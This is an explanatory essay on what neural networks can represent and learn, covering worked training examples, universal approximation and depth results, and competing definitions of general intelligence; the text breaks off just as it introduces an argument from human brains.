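# What deep learning can represent and learn, and whether that includes general intelligence

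## Networks, parameters and the questions to keep apart

Deep learning is a way of making software by training it on examples instead of writing out rules. Developers train a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time until the function's outputs fit the examples. The word "deep" refers to the network's many layers of computation. Today's chatbots, image generators and predictors of protein structure are all made with deep learning.

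Some researchers expect deep learning to lead to general intelligence, roughly the ability to handle the whole range of intellectual tasks that people handle. Others doubt it, for differing reasons. There may be no setting of the parameters that would produce general intelligence, or one may exist that training will not find, or training may find a setting that passes the tests but fails everywhere else. Evidence for one of these doubts is often not evidence for the others.

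### A network in numbers

Mathematicians write a network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ (theta) is the list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, which should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two intermediate values, called hidden units, are enough:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

f = h₁ − 2h₂

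| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The operation max(0, z), known as ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear operation like this, the whole network would compute only a single weighted sum, and no weighted sum fits this table.

The network has nine parameters: four weights on the inputs (all 1), a constant inside each hidden unit (0 and −1), two output weights (1 and −2) and a final constant (0). *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the theory, calls the set of all possible values of θ the parameter space. Here that space has nine dimensions, and the network in the table is one point in it. The larger of the two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek presents in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion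 parameters, so its parameter space has 1.6 trillion dimensions.

### One step of training

Training is meant to lower the loss, which measures the network's error on the data. Suppose the last output weight starts at −1 instead of −2. The network still gets three of the four possible inputs right, but for (1, 1) it outputs 1 instead of 0. With squared error summed over the four inputs, the loss is 1.

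Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write the rule as θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the list of slopes and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In the example, only the input (1, 1) contributes. A tiny rise in the output there raises the loss by twice that amount. The first output weight multiplies h₁ = 2, so its slope is 2 × 2 = 4. The second multiplies h₂ = 1, so its slope is 2. The final constant also has slope 2. The input weights and the constant of the first hidden unit have slope 2 each, and those of the second have slope −2, because the second unit enters the output with a minus sign.

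With η = 0.01, the output weights move from 1 and −1 to 0.96 and −1.02, and the other parameters shift by 0.02 each. The output at (1, 1) falls from 1 to 0.76, and the total loss falls from 1 to 0.62, but the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which were exactly right, fall to 0.86. A step five times as long brings the output at (1, 1) to −0.17, close to its target, but lowers the other two to 0.32, so the total loss only falls to 0.96. Training takes many small steps because the slopes describe the loss only near the current point. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a sample of the data for each step, since computing the loss on all of it every time would take too much computation.

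### Many settings, one function

Exchanging the two hidden units of the finished network turns the constants (0, −1) into (−1, 0) and the output weights (1, −2) into (−2, 1). The result is a different point in parameter space but the same function, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. For a layer with 2,048 hidden units, the number of possible orderings has nearly 5,900 digits. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and constant by ten and dividing its output weight by ten also leaves the function unchanged. The same holds for any positive factor, so whole curves of parameter settings give the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue these symmetries and find them in the components of current language models as well.

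The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) defined it in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, whose title states their explanation of why training works. Gradient descent changes the parameter settings, but correctness and intelligence are properties of the function. Different settings can compute the same function, and *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) proves that the set of settings that do so has a higher dimension in some regions of parameter space than in others.

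So if one setting of the parameters amounts to general intelligence, an enormous number do. That alone does not make such a setting easy to find, because useless functions also have many equivalent settings.

### Language models

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining is gradient descent on this prediction task over a huge body of text. The loss on one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It is about 1.39 if that probability was 25%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 0 if it was 100%. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the same objective as maximising the sum of log P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎), where xₜ is the token at position t and x₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains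 the correct next token for each prediction. DeepSeek pretrained its largest V4 model on 33 trillion tokens.

That model, like most of its rivals, is a transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* for machine translation. An architecture is the fixed form of the function, before training fills in the numbers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers (512 of them in the original base model) and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer of a language model does two things:

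- Attention moves information between positions. Each position produces a "query", which the layer compares with a "key" from every position up to and including its own. The better the match, the more of that position's "value" goes into a weighted average. If there were only two candidates, with match scores of 2 and 0, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12.
- A small ReLU network, of the same kind as the nine-parameter one above but much wider, then processes each position separately.

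The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are parameters. The attention weights are not: the model computes them afresh for each text.

After pretraining, developers keep adjusting the same parameters under other losses. Supervised fine-tuning is next-token prediction again, on selected examples of instructions and good responses. Reinforcement learning doesn't need an example response. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) treats the language model as the agent, the text so far as the state, and each new token as an action. The model writes a response, some procedure scores it, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable. The score can come from a second network trained on human preferences, or from a mechanical check, such as whether a program runs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later revised) describes how DeepSeek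 trained R1-Zero directly from a pretrained base with only mechanical rewards. R1-Zero reasoned well, but the company reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its text was hard to read and mixed languages, and that the successor's training therefore alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning.

Much of that reasoning happens in a chain of thought, intermediate text that a model writes and then reads back before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a few worked examples in the prompt could get a model to write one. With eight examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, reached the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems. Developers have since trained models to write such chains unprompted. Chains of thought might help because one pass through a transformer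 has the same number of layers however hard the problem is, but each token written becomes input to the next pass. What a network can compute in one pass is therefore a separate question from what it can compute when it runs in a loop on its own output.

### Four questions

The disagreements about deep learning can be separated into four questions. Representation concerns whether a suitable parameter setting exists. Reachability concerns whether gradient training can get to one from an ordinary starting point, with data and compute that somebody could supply. Many settings fit the training data equally well, so generalisation concerns whether training finds one that also works on new cases. Explanation concerns whether anyone can say why the result works.

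The first three have rough counterparts in theory. Jiao and colleagues bound the average shortfall of a trained network, compared with the best possible predictor, by a sum:

shortfall ≤ approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimisation error

Approximation error is the error that would remain even with the best network of the given kind. Optimisation error is the gap in training loss between the network that training found and the best fit available. Statistical error is the largest gap, across all networks of that kind, between loss on the sample and loss on the source of the sample. These terms match the questions above imperfectly, especially for generalisation. Statistical error concerns new cases from the same source, so a small value does not show how well a network will handle out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different process. Researchers also tend to work on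 one term at a time. *Optimization for deep learning* (2019) mentions that studies of optimisation sometimes assume the representation error is zero.

None of the terms in the sum covers explanation. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory, but they acknowledge that no unified scientific framework explains how or why trained networks do what they do.

A lookup table shows how little a yes to the first question establishes. Suppose the input is seven switches, each on or off, and the output is a single bit. A complete table has 128 rows, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible tables, about 3 × 10³⁸. A network can store any of them with one hidden unit per row. Each unit's weights make it positive only for that row's input, and its output weight is the row's answer. For this input size, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with fewer hidden units, arranged in two layers of 40, and checked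 that it could express almost every table.

If the network is trained on only 64 of the rows, about 18 quintillion tables (2⁶⁴) agree with all 64, and for any unseen row exactly half of those tables have the wrong answer. The right table is among them, but the training data can't identify it. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their network on complex, random-looking tables, it generalised badly. The nine-parameter network has the same problem. Another setting of its parameters computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁), which is in effect a lookup table with one unit for each row whose answer is 1. Both settings have zero loss on the four inputs. At (0.5, 0.5), which is not in the data, the earlier setting gives 1 and this one gives 0, and the data don't favour either.

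The fact that a network can represent a function does not mean that training can reach it, either. With 300 switches the table has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows. A large enough network could represent it, but nobody could build that network or collect the rows. Training can also fit the data it is given and still produce a network that is useless on new data. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the images in CIFAR10, a standard collection. Networks memorised the random labels almost as quickly as they learn the true ones, but did not generalise at all.

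Anyone could describe exactly how the one-unit-per-row network produces each answer without learning why those answers are right. A network can also work well even though nobody can explain it, which is roughly the case today.

If the answer to the first question is no, training cannot succeed, because the setting it would need to reach does not exist. But a yes does not settle the other questions. The universal approximation theorems guarantee that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, which gives a yes to the first question only.

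### Three objects of dispute

People who argue about the limits of "deep learning" may mean gradient-trained networks in general, transformers, or language models trained on text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says that most, but not all, leading general-purpose models are transformers. Its list of general-purpose systems also includes robot controllers and AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules.

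A limit on all gradient-trained networks also applies to transformers and language models, but a limit on either of those need not apply to all gradient-trained networks. If one language model can do something, however, then some gradient-trained network can. Architectures differ, for example, in how many steps they perform one after another. Vaswani and colleagues point out that an attention layer connects all positions in a constant number of such steps, whereas a recurrent layer, which reads the input symbol by symbol and updates a running state, needs n steps for n symbols. This is one reason transformers train fast. It also means that a limit caused by too few sequential steps may apply to a single pass of a transformer but not to a recurrent network, and perhaps not to the same transformer with a chain of thought.

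The complaint that a language model can only reproduce the statistics of its training text is a claim about generalisation, and it needs evidence about how models generalise. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) defines these statistics exactly, as the frequency with which each token follows each string in the data. A model that matched these frequencies perfectly would have the lowest possible pretraining loss, and it would be a lookup table for language. But the table would have no entry for a string that is not in the data, and most long sentences are new. What a model does with them depends on how training its particular architecture fills in the missing entries. Even if the complaint were correct about pretraining, it would not cover the same parameters after reinforcement learning on programs that have to run, and it would not apply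 to AlphaFold 3, which is not a language model.

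## What general intelligence would require of a network

Whether any setting of a network's parameters amounts to general intelligence depends on how general intelligence is defined. Some researchers score a system's performance over every task a computer could pose, others score how efficiently it learns, and others compare it with people.

### A score over every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn it into a formula:

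Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent: any rule that takes the history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. A network becomes such a rule once somebody connects its outputs to actions.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
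- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose there were only three environments, with invented program lengths, and two agents: a chess machine and a simple learner that remembers which actions have led to reward.

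| What earns the reward | K | Weight | V, chess machine | V, simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the left of two buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Pressing the button not pressed last time | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Winning at chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The chess machine scores 0.001 and the simple learner 0.128. A real description of chess would need far more than ten bits, so chess would carry even less weight. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a simple learner of this kind.

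AIXI is the agent with the highest possible Υ. It is not told which environment it is in, so it uses the weights as its initial probabilities. In the toy case, it would give the left-button environment a probability of about 80%, the alternating one 20% and chess 0.6%. Observing a chessboard would rule out the first two. At each step, AIXI picks the action with the greatest expected future reward, averaged over the environments that still fit its history.

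No program can carry out this calculation over the full, infinite list of environments, because no program can compute K. If one could, a few extra lines would make it search through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. If the whole program took 10,000 bits, the printed string would have a 10,000-bit description, which is a contradiction. (If the program is longer, a higher threshold gives the same result.) Legg and Hutter conclude that AIXI is incomputable. A network with finitely many parameters, stored to finite precision, runs on an ordinary computer, so it can't do AIXI's calculation either.

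A more direct obstacle is that no program does best in every environment. For any program that chooses between two buttons, somebody could write an environment that runs a copy of the program and gives a reward only for pressing the button that the copy does not press. The program would get no reward there, while a different agent could get all of it. If the program randomises, the environment can reward the less likely button.

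But a finite network could come within a millionth of the maximum. The weights add up to at most 1, and so do the rewards in each environment, so finitely many environments and steps account for all but a millionth of AIXI's score. A finite table could list AIXI's action for every history up to that length, and a network with one hidden unit per row could store it. The table exists mathematically, but it is too large for anyone to build.

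Υ is a scale with no pass mark, and it is hard to use as a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that it is "only asymptotically computable". Program lengths also depend on the programming language, and Legg and Hutter admit that changing the language can change how agents rank. The weighting expresses Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data, which *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects as a basis for defining intelligence.

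### Intelligence as efficient learning

Skill by itself proves little, according to Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, because developers can buy any amount of it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks. Roughly, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

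and the score is the average over tasks. Priors are the share of the task's shortest adequate solution that the system already contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information that it receives during training, measured against the same solution. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that would still be missing for someone who had both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training situations perfectly. All three are defined through Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute this score exactly either.

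For example, two learners might reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Both start with priors of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.4 and the other 0.9. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the first and 0.5/1.0 = 0.5 for the second, so the learner that needs less experience counts as twice as intelligent on this task.

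Chollet distinguishes an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. In his example, the intelligent system is the procedure that generates and trains a network, and the trained network with its weights frozen is a skill program. On a strict reading, no network with fixed weights is intelligent, whatever it can do. A fixed table of skills gets no credit for intelligence, however large it is, because all the answers are built in and the generalisation difficulty is therefore zero.

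A network with frozen weights can still change its behaviour. For example, a language model might read the rules of an invented board game, play a few rounds in a chat and play the later rounds better. In Chollet's definition, an intelligent system has a changeable state and two fixed functions, one that updates the state after feedback and one that turns the state into a skill program. The state doesn't have to be weights, so the text of the chat can be the state and the frozen weights can supply the functions. On this reading, some parameter settings are intelligent, but whatever pretraining put into the weights counts as priors and lowers the intelligence score. A model whose training text included a thousand similar games would get little credit for learning one more.

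Chollet does not present this as the only correct definition, and others find it too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to it. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) distinguishes acquisition efficiency from useful structure, because a deployed system that has stopped learning has zero acquisition efficiency but keeps the useful structure it has acquired. This distinction seems closer to ordinary usage, since few people would say that an expert who can no longer form new memories has no intelligence.

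### Comparison with people

Performance definitions avoid incomputable quantities by comparing systems with people. In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the thresholds: a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one above everyone. The language models of 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level of an unskilled person. The levels depend on what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, so any parameter setting that produces the right behaviour qualifies.

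Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, made the comparison more exact. By their definition, a system counts as AGI once its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, gave each a weight of 10%, and adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. Their results, now a year old, were:

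| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for memory storage bear on the question about parameters. In a typical test, the system must recall what the user discussed with it yesterday. A network with frozen weights computes the same function today as it did then, so if yesterday's conversation is not part of today's input, no parameter setting can make the answer depend on it. A score of 100% therefore requires something that changes between sessions, either the weights or a store that the network reads. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a module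 that keeps adjusting the weights. They call the use of very long inputs in place of such a memory a "capability contortion" that hides the weakness.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially. Chollet's definition has the opposite risk of being so narrow that ARC, the puzzle benchmark he built on it, measures only aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

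### Whether humans are general

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to the word "general". "We don't have general intelligence at all. Humans are extremely specialised," he said at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. He makes the case at length with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is poor at chess compared with ordinary software, and that people don't notice such gaps because they judge by human standards.

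Chollet also regards human intelligence as specialised. He points out that people are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map. When asked for the longest route, however, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules, which is to go to the farthest remaining point each time.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun confuses general with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues report his argument, which Elon Musk endorsed, that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a small fraction of the possible problems.

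People can indeed learn only a sliver of all possible functions. For nearly all the seven-switch tables described earlier, a person who had seen half the rows could only guess the rest. But no machine could do better, so this failure does not separate people from some more general intelligence. Hassabis's version is too easy to satisfy. With unlimited time and memory, a laptop that tries every possible program could also learn anything computable, and nobody would call it generally intelligent for that. People are unusual in how many tasks they can learn within a lifetime, and LeCun and Hassabis could agree on that even if they disagreed about whether to call it "general".

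Chollet accepts the limitation but still wants to measure AI against human tasks, since people can't assess much else. Goldfeder and colleagues would instead measure how quickly a system learns useful tasks, including ones that people can't do. Chen, Belkin and colleagues think AI already has human-level intelligence. The title of their 2026 *Nature* article, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite, includes the words "the evidence is clear".

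### A giant lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a list. Its makers have listed every possible conversation up to some length, with a sensible reply to each, and the machine prints the reply that matches the conversation so far. Within that length its answers could be as good as those of the cleverest person, though it only searches a list. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, and that behaviour alone can't establish it.

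The machine passes under Morris and colleagues' principle, which considers only capabilities. Legg and Hutter also place no limits on an agent's internal workings, and a table of AIXI's actions would score almost the maximum on their measure. Chollet gives the table a score of zero. He discusses a simpler case, a chatbot whose engineer has written an answer for each possible query, and attributes all the intelligence to the engineer.

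A network's size limits how many replies it can store in a table like Block's. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of just 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ of 1,000 tokens. The 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's largest V4 model take up 3.2 terabytes when stored at 16 bits each. A network of that size that held good conversations of 1,000 tokens on any subject could not rely on lookup alone, as Block's machine does. It would have to compute most of its replies from regularities that cover many conversations, but it could still be using a large collection of shortcuts that fail on unusual questions.

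### Savants, slow learners and tools

A savant, brilliant at one thing and helpless at others, gets a low score on Υ. Morris and colleagues classify Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", according to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). Hendrycks and colleagues' total handles uneven ability less well. They concede that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) attributes the problem to averaging, which lets strength in one area hide the complete absence of another. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give GPT-5 a total of zero, which seems too harsh for a system with a perfect score in mathematics.

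A network might also be able to learn anything, but only slowly, because it needs too much computation or too much experience. The laptop that tries every program needs too much computation. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs of 300 bits, so at 10¹⁸ programs a second it would take about 2 × 10⁷² seconds. Υ would not penalise this, because it counts steps of interaction and not the computing time between them. Chollet's main formula also leaves out computing time, though he lists it as a possible addition. A network that computes quickly but needs a million games to learn what a person learns in ten would score badly on his formula, but it could meet a performance definition once trained.

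Tools make it unclear what a test measures. Chollet notes that multiplying ten-digit numbers exceeds human working memory, but people can do it with pencil and paper. A model with a notebook is in a similar position, since the notebook contains only what the model writes in it. At the other extreme, a network that forwarded every question to a human expert would pass many tests, but the expert would deserve the credit. Search engines fall in between. Hendrycks and colleagues object that search hides a model's unreliable recall and its lack of memory of its own experience. Their objection is fair for the network, but less so for the whole system, which is what people use.

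### Which versions of the question are open

If general intelligence means doing best in every computable environment, no setting of a network's parameters achieves it, and no person does either. If it means giving acceptable answers on any finite test, a large enough network can achieve it by acting as a lookup table. Neither result depends on anything particular to deep learning.

It is an open question whether a network that somebody could build can be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition does not rule out a network of practical size that, together with a memory that persists between sessions, matches a well-educated adult on all ten abilities. Such a network exists only if networks can represent the necessary computations compactly enough, and training would then have to find it.

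For Chollet, and for Goldfeder and colleagues, whether a network has general intelligence depends on how efficiently it learns. A model that needed 33 trillion tokens of text to match an adult could meet Hendrycks and colleagues' criterion and still do poorly on Chollet's measure. That result would count against the training procedure, but it would not show that no suitable parameter setting exists.

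## Which functions a network can represent

A network with one hidden unit per row can store any finite table. But a finite table can't list every value of a continuous input, such as the angle of a robot's elbow. The universal approximation theorem covers continuous inputs.

### The universal approximation theorem

Networks with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function f of d inputs on a closed, bounded region, such as the one where every input is between 0 and 1. For any error ε above zero, some such network stays within ε of f everywhere in the region.

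Whether the theorem holds depends on the activation, the fixed function (such as ReLU) that each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) traces how mathematicians proved it for more activations. In 1989 George Cybenko proved it for continuous sigmoidal activations, which approach 0 for very negative inputs and 1 for very positive ones. In 1991 Kurt Hornik extended it to every activation that is continuous, bounded and not constant. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues proved that a continuous activation works if and only if it is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because a weighted sum of quadratics, for example, is still a quadratic, however many units there are.

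With ReLU, it is easy to see how such a network could work. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, uses four units to build a bump that equals 1 between a and b and 0 a small distance γ outside:

ReLU((x − a + γ)/γ) − ReLU((x − a)/γ) − ReLU((x − b)/γ) + ReLU((x − b − γ)/γ)

The first unit starts a steep rise just before a, and the second stops it at a. The third starts the descent at b, and the fourth stops it when the sum reaches zero. With a = 0.4, b = 0.5 and γ = 0.01, the sum is 6 − 5 − 0 + 0 = 1 at x = 0.45 and 21 − 20 − 10 + 9 = 0 at x = 0.6.

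For two inputs, a second hidden layer adds a bump in one input to a bump in the other, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. Inside the box where both bumps equal 1, the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If either input is well outside its interval, the output is 0. The network covers the region with such boxes, multiplies each box's output by the value of f at a point in the box, and adds the products, so it is another lookup table, with one row per box. If f hardly changes within each box, the sum is close to f except in the thin margins between boxes, so this construction only guarantees a small average error.

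The theorem does not limit how many units the network needs, and it gives no method for finding the weights from examples. It also guarantees nothing outside the bounded region, where the bump network outputs 0 whatever f does. No finite ReLU network can follow a sine wave along the whole number line, because the network's graph has finitely many straight pieces and the last one continues in the same direction forever.

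### The curse of dimensionality

With boxes of side 0.1, the bump network needs 10 boxes for one input, 100 for two and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. Mathematicians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

Smooth functions need fewer parameters, because a network can cover them with larger boxes and fit a polynomial in each. In *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, Yarotsky (2016) considered all functions whose values and derivatives up to order s never exceed 1 in size. A network can approximate any of them with a maximum error below ε using ε^(−d/s) parameters, up to a logarithmic factor and a constant that depends on d and s. For d = 100, s = 1 and ε = 0.1, ε^(−d/s) is 10¹⁰⁰. For s = 10 it is 10¹⁰, although the constant could be very large.

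Whether a network needs that many parameters depends on whether they must vary continuously with the target function. Yarotsky's matching lower bound assumes they do, so that a slightly different function needs only slightly different weights. His general lower bound, which doesn't make this assumption, has half the exponent. In the example it is 10⁵⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020) constructs networks that improve on the ε^(−d/s) rate by letting the weights change discontinuously with the target.

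A network with a specially designed activation and a fixed number of weights can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. But *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (2017) shows that those weights must be extremely complex or large. A single number with enough digits can hold an entire table of values. Real networks store each parameter in a few bytes, so the number of parameters is a fair measure of their size.

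### Functions that need far fewer parameters

Even a small photograph gives a network thousands of inputs, yet networks classify photographs well. The functions that matter in practice are therefore probably much easier to represent than the hardest functions of the same smoothness.

Andrew Barron identified one such class in 1993. A function in his class is a combination of waves with different directions and frequencies. Its Barron norm is the total strength of the waves, each multiplied by its frequency:

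‖f‖ = ∫ |w| |f̃(w)| dw

Here w gives a wave's direction and frequency, and f̃(w) gives its strength. Mukherjee and Talukdar explain that if every input lies within distance r of the origin, a network with one hidden layer of n + 1 sigmoidal units can achieve an average squared error of at most 4r²‖f‖²/n. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula.

For example, if a network has a hundred inputs, each between −0.5 and 0.5, every input point lies within r = 5 of the origin. If ‖f‖ = 1, about 10,000 units, or about a million parameters, bring the average squared error down to 0.01, a typical error of 0.1. These figures are not directly comparable with 10¹⁰⁰, because Yarotsky's bound limits the maximum error and Barron's limits only the average. The number of units given by Barron's bound can also grow very quickly with d, because the norm may do so for functions that have fine detail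 in many directions at once.

Other functions are easy because they are built from simple parts. Suppose a function of 100 inputs combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. It consists of 99 functions of two inputs each. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, a short note that lists GPT-5 as a co-author, gives the number of units as proportional to

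(number of parts) × ε^(−k/s)

where k is the number of inputs to each part and s is the smoothness of the parts. With 99 parts, k = 2, s = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 9,900, apart from constants that account for errors growing as they pass from one part to the next. The network's connections have to match the structure of the function. With one hidden layer, the general bound is still exponential in d.

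In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains much of deep learning's success. They prove that every function computable in polynomial time is "compositionally sparse", meaning it consists of polynomially many parts with a few inputs each. This property is so common that it does little to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. The number of parts can also be large. If a function of d inputs has d¹⁰ parts, then 100 inputs would mean 10²⁰ parts.

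### What depth adds

The tent map shows how much a network can save by applying simple functions one after another. It needs two ReLU units:

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

As x goes from 0 to 1, T(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If a second copy takes T(x) as its input, it goes through one complete tent while T(x) rises and another while T(x) falls, so T(T(x)) has two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so k copies produce 2ᵏ pieces from 2k units.

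The graph of a ReLU network with one hidden layer can bend at most once per unit. For k = 20, the deep network has 40 units and its graph has 1,048,576 straight pieces, so a network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,048,575 units to match it exactly. Allowing an approximation hardly helps. A one-layer network with 1,000 units has at most 1,001 pieces to follow more than a million rises and falls, so it does little better than a constant output of ½, which is wrong by ¼ on average.

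Telgarsky's *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) proved that the advantage persists when the shallower network also has many layers. For every k, some ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes a function that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate to within an average error of 1/64. For k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, and no network with at most 20 layers and a million units can approximate it that closely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) emphasises that such results concern approximation, not optimisation, so they do not show that training would find the deep network.

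Few people need a function with a million identical peaks, but Yarotsky found an ordinary use for the tent map. For x between 0 and 1,

x² ≈ x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − …

After ten tent terms, the error is less than one part in four million. Since xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²), three squaring networks can be combined into one that multiplies. A deep network can therefore multiply accurately with few units, using only weighted sums and ReLU.

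Even deep networks must be large to represent most functions, however. Telgarsky also proved that if enough points are labeled at random, then with high probability every parameter setting of a given network misclassifies at least a quarter of them. The number of points needed depends on the number of parameters and layers, but the result applies to deep networks as well as shallow ones.

### Circuits and programs

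Digital computers are made of logic gates, and a network can reproduce each gate exactly. If x and y are 0 or 1, then

- NOT x = 1 − x
- x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)
- x OR y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

A network with at most about a million ReLU units can compute the same function as a circuit with a million gates, if its connections can skip layers. The network reproduces each gate's output as exactly 0 or 1, so no error builds up.

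A program can be turned into a circuit in which each layer holds the contents of the computer's memory at one moment. In T steps a simple machine can use at most about T memory cells, so T layers of T cells are enough. Livni (2017) sketches a proof in *Lecture 6* that a network of size proportional to T² can carry out any computation of at most T steps. Poggio mentions a more careful construction that needs only about T log T gates. For a million steps, that is about 20 million gates instead of a trillion.

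These results apply to a fixed input length and a fixed number of steps. A longer computation needs a larger network or one that runs in a loop, and what a transformer can compute in a single pass is also limited. The results also do not help with functions that have no short program, which include most Boolean functions. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports experiments in which larger networks typically failed even to approximate randomly chosen Boolean functions of matching size, but did much better with additional units between input and output.

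### The existence argument from human brains

If networks can simulate any bounded computation, they should be able to simulate a person. The argument runs:

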